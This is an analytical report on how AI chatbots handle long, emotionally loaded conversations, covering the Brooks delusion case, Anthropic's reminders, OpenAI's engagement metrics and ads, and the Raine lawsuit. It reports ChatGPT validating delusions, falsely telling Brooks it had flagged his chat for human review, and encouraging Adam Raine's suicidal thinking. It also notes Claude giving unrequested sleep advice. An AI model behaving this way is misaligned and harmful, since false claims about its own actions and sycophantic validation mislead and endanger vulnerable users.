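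| Point in the exchange | What ChatGPT did | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks thinks he has found critical weaknesses in the internet | Urged him to alert the National Security Agency | Admit that it couldn't verify the finding, and suggest he show it to someone he trusts |
| The talk turns to science-fiction weapons | Encouraged him to build a tractor beam and an energy shield | Explain that these don't exist, and ask how he has been sleeping |
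| He considers signals from his future self | Treated them as evidence that he couldn't die | Contradict this plainly and urge him to see a doctor |
| He realises that none of it was true and wants to report it | Claimed to have sent the chat for human review | Say that it can't do this, and tell him how to reach OpenAI |

The belief that he couldn't die was the most urgent of these because it might have led him to take a fatal risk. It closely resembles the belief of the sleepless driver in an example OpenAI published three months later.

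Tools that already existed could have detected the problem. Adler ran OpenAI's own safety software on ChatGPT's messages to Brooks afterwards and found that it repeatedly flagged them. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. The failure seems to have been that nobody had set up a response to such warnings.

The end of the conversation is the most troubling part for anyone designing a referral. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report what had happened, it told him that it had escalated the conversation and that several critical flags were awaiting human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. A user who believes that a person is already looking into his case has less reason to contact one himself.

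Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing severe psychological harm. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. When he objected, support sent him general advice about chatbots' mistakes. Adler proposes that companies give their chatbots an up-to-date list of the chatbots' abilities, regularly test whether the chatbots describe those abilities honestly, and staff support teams for users in crisis. He accepts that OpenAI receives an enormous number of messages and that answering them properly would be expensive. The first two proposals are much cheaper. They have also become more important since OpenAI introduced a real human review for Trusted Contact, because users now need to know when it applies.

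Brooks broke free with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. Gemini had not spent three weeks agreeing with him, so it had no earlier replies to stay consistent with. One case proves little, but it suggests that he needed to leave that particular conversation and that a different chatbot could help him do so.

### Anthropic's reminder in long Claude chats

In 2025 Anthropic tried to correct Claude's behaviour partway through long chats by adding a block of instructions, known as the long conversation reminder, for Claude to read before its next reply. Anthropic told Claude to stop opening replies with praise, assess users' theories critically and avoid reinforcing beliefs that might be symptoms of mania or psychosis. If Claude noticed such symptoms, it was to share its concerns openly and could suggest talking to a professional or a trusted person. It was also to leave a role-play if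 the user seemed confused about what Claude was.

This would have been good advice for a chatbot talking to Brooks. But the length of the conversation triggered it, and most people who have long chats are not delusional. A novelist discussing chapter twelve or a programmer three hours into a difficult fix could see a friendly chatbot suddenly turn critical.

Some users could also read the instructions in the display of Claude's reasoning. Fitzgerald, in *The Long Conversation Problem*, calls the result dehumanising and argues that it made users feel watched and suspected of mental illness. One user he quotes complained that every long chat had turned into a discussion of how annoying the reminders were. Fitzgerald opposes the feature and does not say how many people were affected, so his article is evidence that the complaint existed but not of how common it was.

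His remedy is also inconsistent, because he wants safety instructions to work invisibly but also wants users to receive clear information and give explicit consent. Hiding the text would have spared people an unpleasant surprise, but they would still have noticed the change in tone and had no way to learn its cause. A better solution is to avoid the sudden change. In August 2025, Anthropic had altered Claude's standing instructions to reduce sycophancy, a change Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*. Such instructions apply from the first message, so the user doesn't get used to a warmer tone and then lose it.

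What replaced the reminder is hard to verify. Codependent AI, a blog by a user who objected to the reminder, reports that Anthropic toned it down after late 2025. The blog quotes a leaked prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 in which the reminder is meant to help Claude remember its instructions, and Claude is to carry on normally if they aren't relevant. Anthropic's official documents aren't enough to settle the matter. Its *System prompts* notes that the company publishes one version of the core instructions for its current models and that some chats use other versions. Willison, a programmer who follows these documents closely, found that Claude also receives blocks of instructions missing from the published text.

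In July 2026, Anthropic introduced break reminders and quiet hours, a gentler option that users can switch on themselves. Users who choose quiet hours are unlikely to feel accused of anything, but the people who most need a break may never open the settings page.

Chatbots also still show unwanted concern. Fortune's *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (2026) reports that nobody, including Anthropic, seemed to fully understand why Claude kept doing this. Advice to sleep would be sensible for Ana at eleven at night but would irritate someone on a night shift. A user who has had three such messages by mistake will probably ignore the fourth.

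### The cost of a false alarm

False alarms become more likely as a chat gets longer. If software checks every message and wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand, a ten-message chat has a 1% chance of at least one false alarm. For a chat of 120 messages like Ana's, the chance is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰ ≈ 11%.

How much this matters depends on what the alarm sets off. Let p be the probability that the user really is in danger, B the benefit of acting if she is, and C the cost of acting if she isn't. Acting is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, or

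p > C / (B + C).

Suppose B is 100. A banner with a helpline number does perhaps 1 unit of harm to a user who doesn't need it, so the app should show it whenever the probability of danger is above about 1%. A mistaken message telling her brother that she may have discussed self-harm could do 50 units of harm, which raises the threshold to 33%. The numbers are invented, but the difference between the thresholds is a reason why a company might let software display a banner and ask a person to check before it contacts a relative.

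Anthropic's crisis feature can redirect a user with little disruption to the conversation. A classifier, a small model that scans the conversation, triggers a banner that points to helplines and trained professionals. The banner appears even when the user is only writing fiction about suicide, but a novelist can ignore it, and Claude needn't change its tone. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of harmless requests on the subject.

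A change in the chatbot's manner is a greater drawback, because it affects every reply that follows. It may also discourage people from mentioning distress. If Ana mentions feeling hopeless and gets a stiff paragraph with a phone number, she may leave such feelings out next time, and the software would then have less to detect. No published figures show how often this happens.

Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested Claude with accounts representing teenagers. Claude offered crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm and persisted when they pushed back or tried to change the subject. But the organisation believes a general assistant can't reliably judge when to give information, when to listen and when to refer someone elsewhere. Replying to Ana's sentence at ten o'clock requires this judgement, and a simple question about what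 she means would probably serve her better than a hotline number or a cheerful change of subject.

### Whether to keep talking in a crisis

If Ana answers that she means her life, the chatbot has to decide whether to keep talking. Anthropic's rules keep Claude from ending the chat at this point. The argument for staying is that a person in despair may have nobody else to talk to and could take a closed chat as one more rejection. Jodi Halpern's warning about teenagers who lost their Character.AI companions overnight supports this, although she was discussing the loss of a whole service. Arthur Evans, who heads the American Psychological Association, favours helping people reach someone they trust while preserving their choice and autonomy, and a forced ending would take that choice away.

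Other clinicians worry more about harm from the conversation itself. In *Psych News Special Report AI Induced Psychosis*, the psychiatrist Adrian Preda advises responding first by pausing harmful AI exposure, attending to safety and arranging a clinical assessment. If a chatbot has helped to build a delusion, each further hour of conversation may strengthen it and delay treatment. In University of Michigan Health's *AI chatbots spark mental health concerns, including psychosis risk*, Stephan Taylor, who chairs the university's psychiatry department, notes how emotionally dependent heavy users become. Dependence strengthens the arguments both for and against a pause, since it makes the pause more useful but also more painful.

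These positions conflict less than they seem to. Preda's framework pairs the pause with an assessment, so it assumes that a clinician or somebody else is there to help when the chat stops. When a chatbot closes the window by itself, there may be nobody there to help.

OpenAI's October 2025 post gives an example in which a user, after many earlier messages, writes that aircraft are hovering over the house, stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones, and begs for help to make it stop. The sample reply states clearly that no aircraft can do this. It offers breathing and grounding exercises, suggests talking to a professional, a friend or a doctor, and gives a crisis line number. It then adds "Let's keep talking" and a question about which part feels most frightening.

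Someone worried about abandoning the user would defend this ending because the user is terrified, may be alone, and might see a chat that shuts down as further proof of a plot. Someone who follows Preda would object that the user has already sent many messages about the aircraft and that the last question invites more. The chatbot asks the user to contact a person but then gives them a reason to keep chatting.

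It is probably better to keep the chat open and change the subject. The chatbot could ask who is nearby, help write a two-line message to that person and stay available until they answer, without returning to the subject of the aircraft. Once somebody is with the user, there is little reason to keep the chat open, and Preda's advice applies. This is a judgement, because no published study appears to have compared how people fare after a chatbot continues, narrows or closes such a conversation. OpenAI could test part of it safely by varying only the last lines of the reply and counting how many users tap the helpline link or contact somebody.

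Brooks's case calls for a different answer. For most of his three weeks he seems to have been more excited than desperate, so ending the conversation early carried less risk of abandoning him in an emergency. A new chat would have removed the million words of agreement that ChatGPT was staying consistent with, but also the evidence that he was in trouble. Safety summaries could carry that evidence into the new chat, but as of May 2026 OpenAI used them only for suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they would not cover a user who, like Brooks, believes he has broken the internet.

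## What developers say they optimise for and what they have done

OpenAI announced ChatGPT's break reminder in an August 2025 post that also explained how the company judges the product. OpenAI wrote that it doesn't aim to hold people's attention. It said it cares more about whether people do what they came to do than about time spent or clicks, and that it believes less time in the product is often a sign of success. But it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

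By that standard, Ana's three hours count for little, but her return the next evening counts as a good result.

### What a return visit leaves open

A count of return visits doesn't distinguish people who go back to something that helps them from people who go back to something they wish they could leave alone, like the Reddit users who kept reinstalling Character.AI.

The number of daily active users has the same weakness as a measure. Suppose 100 people each open an app every other day, so that an average of 50 use it each day. If the company wants to raise that average by 5%, to 52.5, it could do so in at least three ways.

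| What changes | Extra users on an average day |
|---|---|
| Five new people join and also come every other day | 2.5 |
| All 100 users come one extra day about every six weeks | 2.5 |
| Five of the 100 start coming every single day | 2.5 |

The company has hit its target whether the five people in the last row are using the app to practise Spanish, which is probably doing them good, or have stopped seeing their friends. To tell the difference, it would need to know who returned more often and why.

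### Companionship in the Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public rulebook for how its models should behave. In an autumn update, OpenAI (2025) added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which bars the model from any kind of relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for human ones. The section has "root" authority, the highest of five levels, so neither users nor companies building on OpenAI's models can override it.

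In OpenAI's examples, if a user confesses romantic feelings, the model may say that they are natural, and that they are fine as long as they don't affect the user's real-life relationships. It may not claim a special connection in return. If a user feels lonely, the model may offer to talk, but it may not say that it wishes it could hold them. The rule restricts what the model says about the relationship but doesn't limit how long they chat, so Ana could talk to a fully compliant ChatGPT for three hours every night.

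Another part of the same edition makes it harder for the model to wind a chat down. In conversations about mental health, OpenAI tells the model that it "should never change or quit the conversation". The reason is clear from one of the forbidden replies, in which the model tells a user who admits to suicidal thoughts that it isn't comfortable and would like to talk about something else. That would be a terrible answer, but the same instruction, read literally, also discourages the model from steering someone away from a subject she has gone over for two hours. This instruction ranks lower than the one on real-world ties, so Ana could override it by asking ChatGPT to change the subject whenever she brings up her ex.

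OpenAI has updated the Model Spec twice since. In December 2025 it added principles for users aged 13 to 17 (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*), and in August 2026 it clarified how the model should relate to teenagers. Neither update's summary in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists a change to the rule on real-world ties for adults.

The Model Spec is a target for how OpenAI's models should behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says that it usually writes the rules up to three months ahead of what its models do, and that the models don't yet fully follow them. It also published a set of test scenarios and a chart of how well successive models comply with each section. The tests cover as many rules as possible with a small number of examples, so they are unlikely to show whether a model still respects a user's real-world ties after 300 messages.

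The rules also cover only the model, not the whole product. Even if a model follows every rule, its developer could have released it because people came back more often in an A/B test.

### Promises about time and advertising

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would soon test ads in ChatGPT. Without ads, a long chat on the free version mostly costs the company money. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) contains its firmest statement on engagement: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." The company also promised to keep advertisers from influencing answers or seeing conversations, and to put users' trust and experience before revenue.

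Two months later, OpenAI used narrower wording in its post on the Model Spec. It described a commitment to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". OpenAI doesn't explain how it would decide which time is beneficial. The October 2025 version of the section cited in the post forbids the model to pursue revenue or push upgrades but doesn't mention time. OpenAI may have added that since, or the post may describe the section's purpose more than its text.

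None of these statements covers return visits or the number of messages, and advertising income depends more on those than on time spent. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisers can pay for each view of an ad or for each click. An additional answer that carries an ad always earns money if the advertiser pays by view, but otherwise only if the user clicks the ad.

The plan contains a useful safeguard for emotional conversations. OpenAI said that ads would not be eligible to appear near topics such as health and mental health, or in accounts it believes belong to minors. Its *Ad policies* also define a category of personal vulnerability that includes grief, loneliness and relationship distress. If the software classifies Ana's conversation this way and shows no ads, her messages bring in no ad revenue, and stopping her early would only save OpenAI money.

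The safeguard doesn't remove the incentive entirely. If Ana gets into the habit of opening ChatGPT every evening, she will probably also ask it about recipes and hotels, and those answers can carry ads. A company with this business model gains from her habit even if it earns nothing from the conversations that created it.

According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, people on the free version can turn off ads, but they then get fewer free messages a day. OpenAI, like Chai, is therefore willing to limit use when somebody has to pay for it. A lonely user who turns ads off may run into a firmer limit than the break reminder, though one unrelated to her wellbeing.

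### GPT-4o's return and "Code Orange"

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, its warmest model, with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional ideas. Some users called the new model cold and felt that they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI gave paying subscribers GPT-4o back.

In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

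The memo shows that managers treated the safer model's weaker appeal as a commercial problem, to be fixed by raising daily users 5% in under three months. It doesn't show that anyone proposed weakening a safeguard, and it doesn't contradict OpenAI's public statements, since the company openly tracks return visits. The employees described no matching target for emotional reliance. A team working to the daily-user target would need a strong reason to make break reminders harder to dismiss.

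That same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax some restrictions. He wrote that ChatGPT should act like a friend if a user wants that, "not because we are usage-maxxing". About two weeks later, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users were in trouble. In addition to the 0.15% of weekly users with signs of emotional attachment, 0.07%, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI also reported that ChatGPT's replies to such users had improved, which may be what Altman meant, though better replies do not necessarily mean that fewer people are in trouble.

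Users could now choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". The Model Spec ranks personalisation below the rule on real-world ties, so this choice isn't supposed to weaken that rule. A friendlier tone may still increase attachment without breaking any rule. In the steering trials, people became most attached to the moderately warm version, and nobody outside OpenAI has published measurements of how warm these personalities are on that scale.

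Altman also promised erotic conversations for verified adults from December 2025. OpenAI had forbidden developers to use its technology for adult content since 2021. It said it would ask a new council of outside experts how erotica might affect wellbeing. The feature did not launch in December, and the Financial Times reported in March 2026 that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely. OpenAI's release notes up to August 2026 list no such feature.

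Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Altman declared a "code red" in a further memo in December, delaying work on advertising and promising more personalisation. Business Today reported that by February ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month. Competitors' moves, new models and word of mouth could all have contributed, so the growth doesn't show that a warmer tone brought people back.

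OpenAI changed the tone of its models several times in early 2026, not always in the same direction. It made the default personality more conversational in January and more measured in February. An update on 3 March reduced "dead ends" that interrupt the flow of a conversation, and another on 16 March reduced teaser-style phrases, such as an offer to reveal three more things.

By removing teasers, the second March update probably reduced the number of messages users sent. A teaser works much like the hint at something unsaid, the most effective tactic in De Freitas's experiments. Its removal is reasonable evidence that OpenAI doesn't put maximising messages above everything else, though the company may simply have listened to annoyed users. OpenAI didn't explain in the notes how the teasers got into the model's replies.

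When OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that about 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which at ChatGPT's size is hundreds of thousands of people. Most of the model's users had evidently moved on, so OpenAI gave up much less by retiring it than it would have in August 2025. OpenAI left the model available to developers, so other companies could keep using it.

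### Grief after an update

The protests over GPT-4o had a precedent in February 2023, when the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. Adult subscribers outside Italy also lost the feature, and some took its removal as a romantic rejection. A few weeks later, Replika restored it for people who had joined before the change.

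*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* that compares the two episodes. De Freitas and his colleagues analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, covering the 30 days before and after each update. They classified each post by mood and main emotion and looked for explicit expressions of loss.

| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
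|---|---|---|
| Notice given | None | Announced in advance |
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Share of posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

People wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Some of those who mentioned mental health used words such as "depressed", "suicide" or "can't cope". De Freitas points out that these words are not diagnoses. People who post on such forums are also likely to be heavier users than most.

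The change in mood may also come from a change in who was posting. Suppose 100 posts on the Replika forum before the update included 13 negative ones. If everyone carried on as before and 40 extra posts complained about the update, 53 of 140 posts, or 38%, would be negative. The distress in those 40 posts would be real, but the rise from 13% to 38% wouldn't mean that a quarter of Replika's users had become unhappy.

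The reaction was stronger on the Replika forum. That fits the app's focus on intimate relationships, but Replika also gave no warning and removed something specific that people had paid for. Two updates are too few to separate these explanations.

De Freitas thinks attachment to a chatbot can give people a sense of security and isn't a problem in itself, but he sees a danger that a company can then hurt them by changing its product. Greater attachment among users strengthens the case for a less seductive model, but it also makes the change more painful for them. A company can make the change easier by giving notice and keeping both versions available for a period. OpenAI gave two weeks' notice of the final retirement of GPT-4o, which was short for anyone who had come to rely on it every evening.

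The grief also makes complaints a poor guide to whether an update was a mistake. People who lose something harmful but comforting will protest as loudly as people who lose something good. Those who are relieved to be using a chatbot less have little reason to post about it.

### Other developers

Anthropic has published the most explicit position on engagement of any developer. In the constitution it released for Claude in January 2026, the company says it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone we return to because they add something to our lives and not out of compulsion. It also says Claude should avoid encouraging reliance that a person wouldn't endorse on reflection. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

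What a person would think on reflection is a better standard than return visits, because some people come back against their own better judgement. But it is hard to measure, and Claude usually has to guess it from the person's messages.

In February 2026, Anthropic explained why Claude would carry no advertising. It argued that even ads kept separate from the answers would give the company a reason to care about how long users stay and how often they return, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. In its example, a user mentions trouble sleeping, and an assistant with ads has a reason to look for something to sell instead of just exploring the causes. Anthropic publicised its position in commercials that mocked chatbots with ads. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the commercials dishonest and said that his company would never run ads in the way they depicted.

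OpenAI answers that advertising pays for free access. This is a serious point, since someone who can't afford a subscription may gain more from a chatbot with ads than from none. Anthropic can also maintain its position more easily because it earns most of its revenue from businesses and subscribers. It still has a financial interest in return visits, since people who stop using Claude will eventually stop paying for it. Anthropic also left itself room to change its position, promising only to be open about its reasons if it does.

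In October 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI business, similarly wrote that the company was not "chasing engagement or optimizing for screen time" with its assistant Copilot, and he ruled out erotic chatbots. This is a change from its approach to earlier social chatbots. The team behind XiaoIce, which Microsoft launched in China in 2014, named the number of exchanges per session as its main measure of success and reported an average of 23.

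Google has said less about engagement. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads its AI laboratory, said that Google had no plans for ads in Gemini and that he was surprised OpenAI had moved into advertising so early.

Meta is more open about wanting engagement. Its researchers named engagement as the goal when describing how they train the company's AI characters. But in January 2026 Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to those characters while it built a new version with parental controls. Character.AI took a bigger step when it banned open-ended chat for under-18s, because chat was its main product.

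Replika's product matches its stated aims less closely. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, has warned in a TED talk that companions designed to maximise engagement could be extremely dangerous, and has proposed judging them by whether people flourish. But when Rauh and colleagues examined the app in November 2025, it rewarded users for visiting every day and for reaching new relationship levels. xAI has taken the opposite approach to Microsoft. In July 2025 it gave its chatbot Grok an animated companion called Ani, with an affection score that rises when the user pleases her.

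### Criticism from former staff and outsiders

Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the company's language model in 2020, when the companion app Replika was using it. She asked about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. Replika users were writing that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal tendencies. Krueger thought letting the app use the model was risky, and the two companies eventually stopped working together. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm had been foreseen.

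When the newspaper asked about usage, OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, said the company builds ChatGPT to help people thrive and tracks return visits because they show that it is useful. Wong did not address Krueger's point about what the company knew in 2020. However, the danger Krueger saw was in another company's app, built on a model without today's safety training, and OpenAI did act on it by restricting adult content.

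Steven Adler, the former safety lead who analysed Allan Brooks's conversation, argued in the New York Times in October 2025 that the public shouldn't have to take OpenAI's word that it had dealt with the mental health problems before it brought back erotica. OpenAI had published its first estimates of those problems the day before. Adler welcomed the estimates but noted that they included no earlier figures for comparison, and he asked for regular reports, perhaps every quarter.

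Zoë Hitzig, an economist, left OpenAI in February 2026 on the day its advertising test began. In an essay for the same newspaper, she wrote that people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears and relationships, believing it had no agenda. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but feared that later ones would not, because the income would give the company strong reasons to override its rules. OpenAI's reply is those principles, which include a promise that some ad-free version will always exist, but the company could abandon them.

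*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, suggests that regulators could require independent audits of advertising systems and a strict separation between the staff who optimise ads and those who shape the model's behaviour. This separation would help only if it also covered the product managers who have to meet targets for daily users.

OpenAI's Joanne Jang, who then led its work on model behaviour, addressed emotional bonds in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*. She acknowledged that a model's behaviour results from both deliberate choices and unintended effects of training, and she promised more tests of emotional impact and an open account of the results. TechRadar's *OpenAI's high-minded approach to AI-human relationships ignores reality* objects that she treated these bonds as a future possibility when many people had already formed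 them. The October estimates later fulfilled part of Jang's promise, and they support TechRadar's objection because the figure was already more than a million people a week.

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued since her book *Alone Together* (2011) that machines offer the illusion of companionship without the demands of friendship, and that people who get used to it may find real relationships harder to bear. This objection is more basic than those about metrics or ads. It would apply even to a chatbot that followed the Model Spec perfectly, because the chatbot would still listen patiently at any hour and never need anything back. OpenAI's answer is that ChatGPT should encourage people to see their friends. Whether encouragement is enough is partly an empirical question, and the year-long Character.AI survey found only a weak link between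 chatting and seeing less of other people.

### The case for leaving adults alone

Some of Krueger's colleagues argued in 2020 that adults should be free to do what they wanted with Replika. Altman made the same argument about erotica in 2025, writing that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in an interview that year that when people value something and an outsider thinks it is bad for them, the outsider is usually wrong.

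According to a poll that Boles cites, 27% of Americans use chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice or company. Most of them are probably fine, and some have few alternatives at eleven at night. Adults are free to spend whole weekends on novels or video games, so it would be odd to ask someone to justify an hour with a chatbot because they enjoyed it.

Frequent use is also weak evidence of harm. A programmer may open Claude forty times a day, and someone learning to live with diabetes may well ask ChatGPT about every meal. A company that tried to reduce all return visits would mostly make its product worse for people like these.

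But the argument applies to a person's considered choice, and a chatbot can influence that choice while she is making it. Ana might decide at eight to chat for half an hour and still be there at eleven because each reply ended with a question. Respecting her autonomy would mean favouring the decision she made at eight. That supports letting her set a limit in advance that she can't dismiss with one tap, and it doesn't justify the company trying to talk her out of leaving. Zuckerberg's rule of thumb also works badly for people who say they use a chatbot too much, since they agree with the outsider.

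### Figures that outsiders could check

Developers could settle much of this dispute with data they probably already have.

| Claim | Figure that would test it |
|---|---|
| The company doesn't try to hold attention | The share of users who chat for more than one, two and four hours a day, with work and personal use shown separately |
| Return visits show usefulness | The share of daily users who say they would like to use the chatbot less |
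| Time spent doesn't influence decisions | The measures used to choose between finished models, and any case in which the company released the version that people used less |
| Ads stay away from vulnerable users | An outside audit of how often ads appear in conversations about grief, loneliness or a break-up |
| The model supports real-world ties | Test scores after 10, 100 and 300 messages |
| New models reduce emotional reliance | The same estimate every quarter, by the same method, with error rates |

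The second row would be easy to produce with a one-question survey of a few thousand daily users. If 3% of them wanted to cut down, OpenAI's reading of return visits would be roughly right, but if 30% did, the company would have to explain why it still counts their visits as a success. The survey would need to separate out people who use ChatGPT mainly for work, because a programmer who wants to rely on it less has a different problem from Ana's.

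The third row matters most for interruptions, and companies are least likely to publish it because it would reveal their method of choosing models to competitors. An outside auditor could check it without making the details public. After the April 2025 update, OpenAI promised that doubts about a model's behaviour could block a launch, and the auditor would need to ask only how often they have done so since.

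## Lawsuits over design and laws that require interruptions

Lawsuits can reveal figures that developers prefer not to publish, because each side can demand the other's internal documents before trial. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, a Californian student who had confided in ChatGPT for months. Courthouse News calls it the first known wrongful-death suit against the company. Other families and the state of Kentucky have sued Character.AI. Lawmakers in New York and California and regulators in China have written rules for long chats.

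### A chatbot as a defective product

American product liability law developed around things like cars and power tools. Under strict liability, an injured person has to show that the product had a defect and that the defect contributed to her injury, but not that the maker was careless. The chatbot suits mainly allege a design defect, which is a flaw in the plan and so affects every copy, and a failure to warn, which means the maker knew or could have known of a danger and didn't tell users. Most plaintiffs add negligence claims based on the same facts, and for those they have to show that the maker didn't take reasonable care.

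In California a plaintiff can prove a design defect in two ways. She can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use, or the court can weigh the design's risks against its benefits. Under the second test, the state supreme court's 1978 decision in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* requires a maker whose design caused an injury to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. If no study shows whether closing a suicidal user's chat is safer than keeping it open, the maker could lose a dispute about interruptions because it has the burden of proof.

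The plaintiffs argue that the company built in features that encourage attachment, that the attachment drew a vulnerable person away from other people, and that a safer design was available. Each feature also has good uses. Memory, for example, spares a user from explaining her illness every time. The steering trials found that warmer chatbots increased separation distress but had no measurable effect on average health. These averages don't settle a lawsuit, because a court has to decide what happened to one person, who may be very different from the average participant.

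A court must also accept that the chatbot is a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to the contents of a mushroom guide, although two readers who relied on it became so ill that they needed liver transplants. The court reasoned that product law covers objects, not ideas. Chatbot companies can argue that replies are ideas too, so plaintiffs focus on the chatbot's design, such as its memory, age checks and lack of any mechanism to stop a dangerous chat.

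### What the Raines allege

The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, which the family's law firm, Edelson PC, filed in San Francisco, alleges that Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for homework in September 2024 and by late autumn was telling it that he felt lonely and anxious. It alleges that his daily use rose from under an hour in December to nearly four hours in March. It also alleges that when he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, the chatbot replied that his brother had met only the side of him he chose to show, while ChatGPT had seen everything.

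The lawyers blame five features of GPT-4o: its memory for personal details, humanlike mannerisms, excessive agreement, persistent attempts to keep the conversation going, and availability at any hour. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that no safety feature ended the chats, alerted his parents or put him in touch with a person. If those confidence scores were roughly right, the 23 messages would be well above the 33% threshold for contacting a relative in the earlier hypothetical example.

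The central charge is that OpenAI put continued engagement and session length ahead of Adam's safety (Fortune, 2025). The lawyers base much of their argument about motive on the wording and timing of OpenAI's written rules, which outsiders can check.

### "Change or quit the conversation"

The lawyers allege that OpenAI replaced a clear refusal rule with an instruction to stay in conversations about suicide, and that it did so to keep people engaged. Three editions of the Model Spec contain the disputed phrase.

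| Edition | On leaving a mental health conversation | On self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2024 | "should not change or quit the conversation" (a default, which users can override) | "must not encourage or enable self-harm" (a rule, which they can't) |
| 12 February 2025 | "should never change or quit the conversation" (user level, which users can override) | Same wording (platform level, which they can't) |
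| 27 October 2025 | Same as February | Same wording (root level, the highest) |

The allegation about the phrase is therefore correct, but the texts don't support everything the lawyers conclude from it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) was a first draft. The company wrote that it had not yet used the document in that form, although parts drew on guidance it had used in training. So the draft alone can't show what OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to do when it launched the model five days later.

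The lawyers also object that in February 2025 OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and put it in a section on risky situations, where the model should merely "try" to prevent imminent harm. But OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a separate section, "Do not encourage self-harm", that still uses the words "must not" and gives an example of the model refusing a request for methods. The lawyers acknowledge this ban and argue that OpenAI knew it didn't work.

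The older rule was probably narrower than the lawyers claim. Under the 2022 guidelines, as quoted in the complaint, the assistant had to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". The lawyers read this as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but a teenager who writes that he feels hopeless isn't asking for such content. The complaint also dates the end of the refusal rule to May 2024 in one place and February 2025 in another.

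A refusal doesn't close a chat either, because the user can still type another message. The 2024 draft describes refusing copyright requests. The lawyers conflate refusing a request with ending a conversation when they cite OpenAI's treatment of copyright requests as proof that it could have ended Adam's conversations.

The February edition already forbade a reply that changes the subject when a user is suicidal, which suggests a reason for the phrase other than engagement. It also rejected a reply that opens with "I am not a therapist" before giving a hotline. Crisis counsellors also stay on the line while refusing to help with a suicide plan, so the instructions to do both aren't the "unresolvable contradiction" that the lawyers describe.

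Some of the replies in the complaint clearly broke the ban on encouragement. In one, ChatGPT told Adam that he didn't owe anyone his survival and offered to help him write to his parents. The lawyers say the product was working exactly as designed, but under the written rules it failed to follow its design. That failure may help the family just as much, since an ordinary consumer would expect the product to follow its safety rules.

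The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), published two months after the suit, keeps the phrase and extends the supportive approach to indirect hints, such as a remark that everyone might be better off without the user. The lawyers regard OpenAI's refusal to restore the 2022 rule as the most telling part of its response. They also cite a group of clinicians who recommended in September 2025 that ChatGPT immediately answer any suicidal message by saying that it isn't human and can't give the support the user needs, and by asking them to contact someone they trust or a crisis line. This reply would redirect the user without closing the chat.

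### OpenAI's answer

On the day of the suit, OpenAI repeated that it doesn't aim to hold people's attention. It also wrote that it had trained its models since early 2023 to respond supportively to talk of self-harm. If that is true, the company began to move away from flat refusals more than a year before GPT-4o, which weakens the claim that it made this change for that model's launch.

OpenAI acknowledged that its product's safeguards can degrade in long conversations, without conceding that this weakness caused Adam's death. The lawyers argue that OpenAI had hidden the flaw until they exposed it, but their own evidence includes OpenAI's technical report on GPT-5, published 19 days before the suit. In that report, GPT-4o scored 73.5% for handling requests for self-harm instructions in longer test conversations, which the lawyers contrast with its 100% on single messages.

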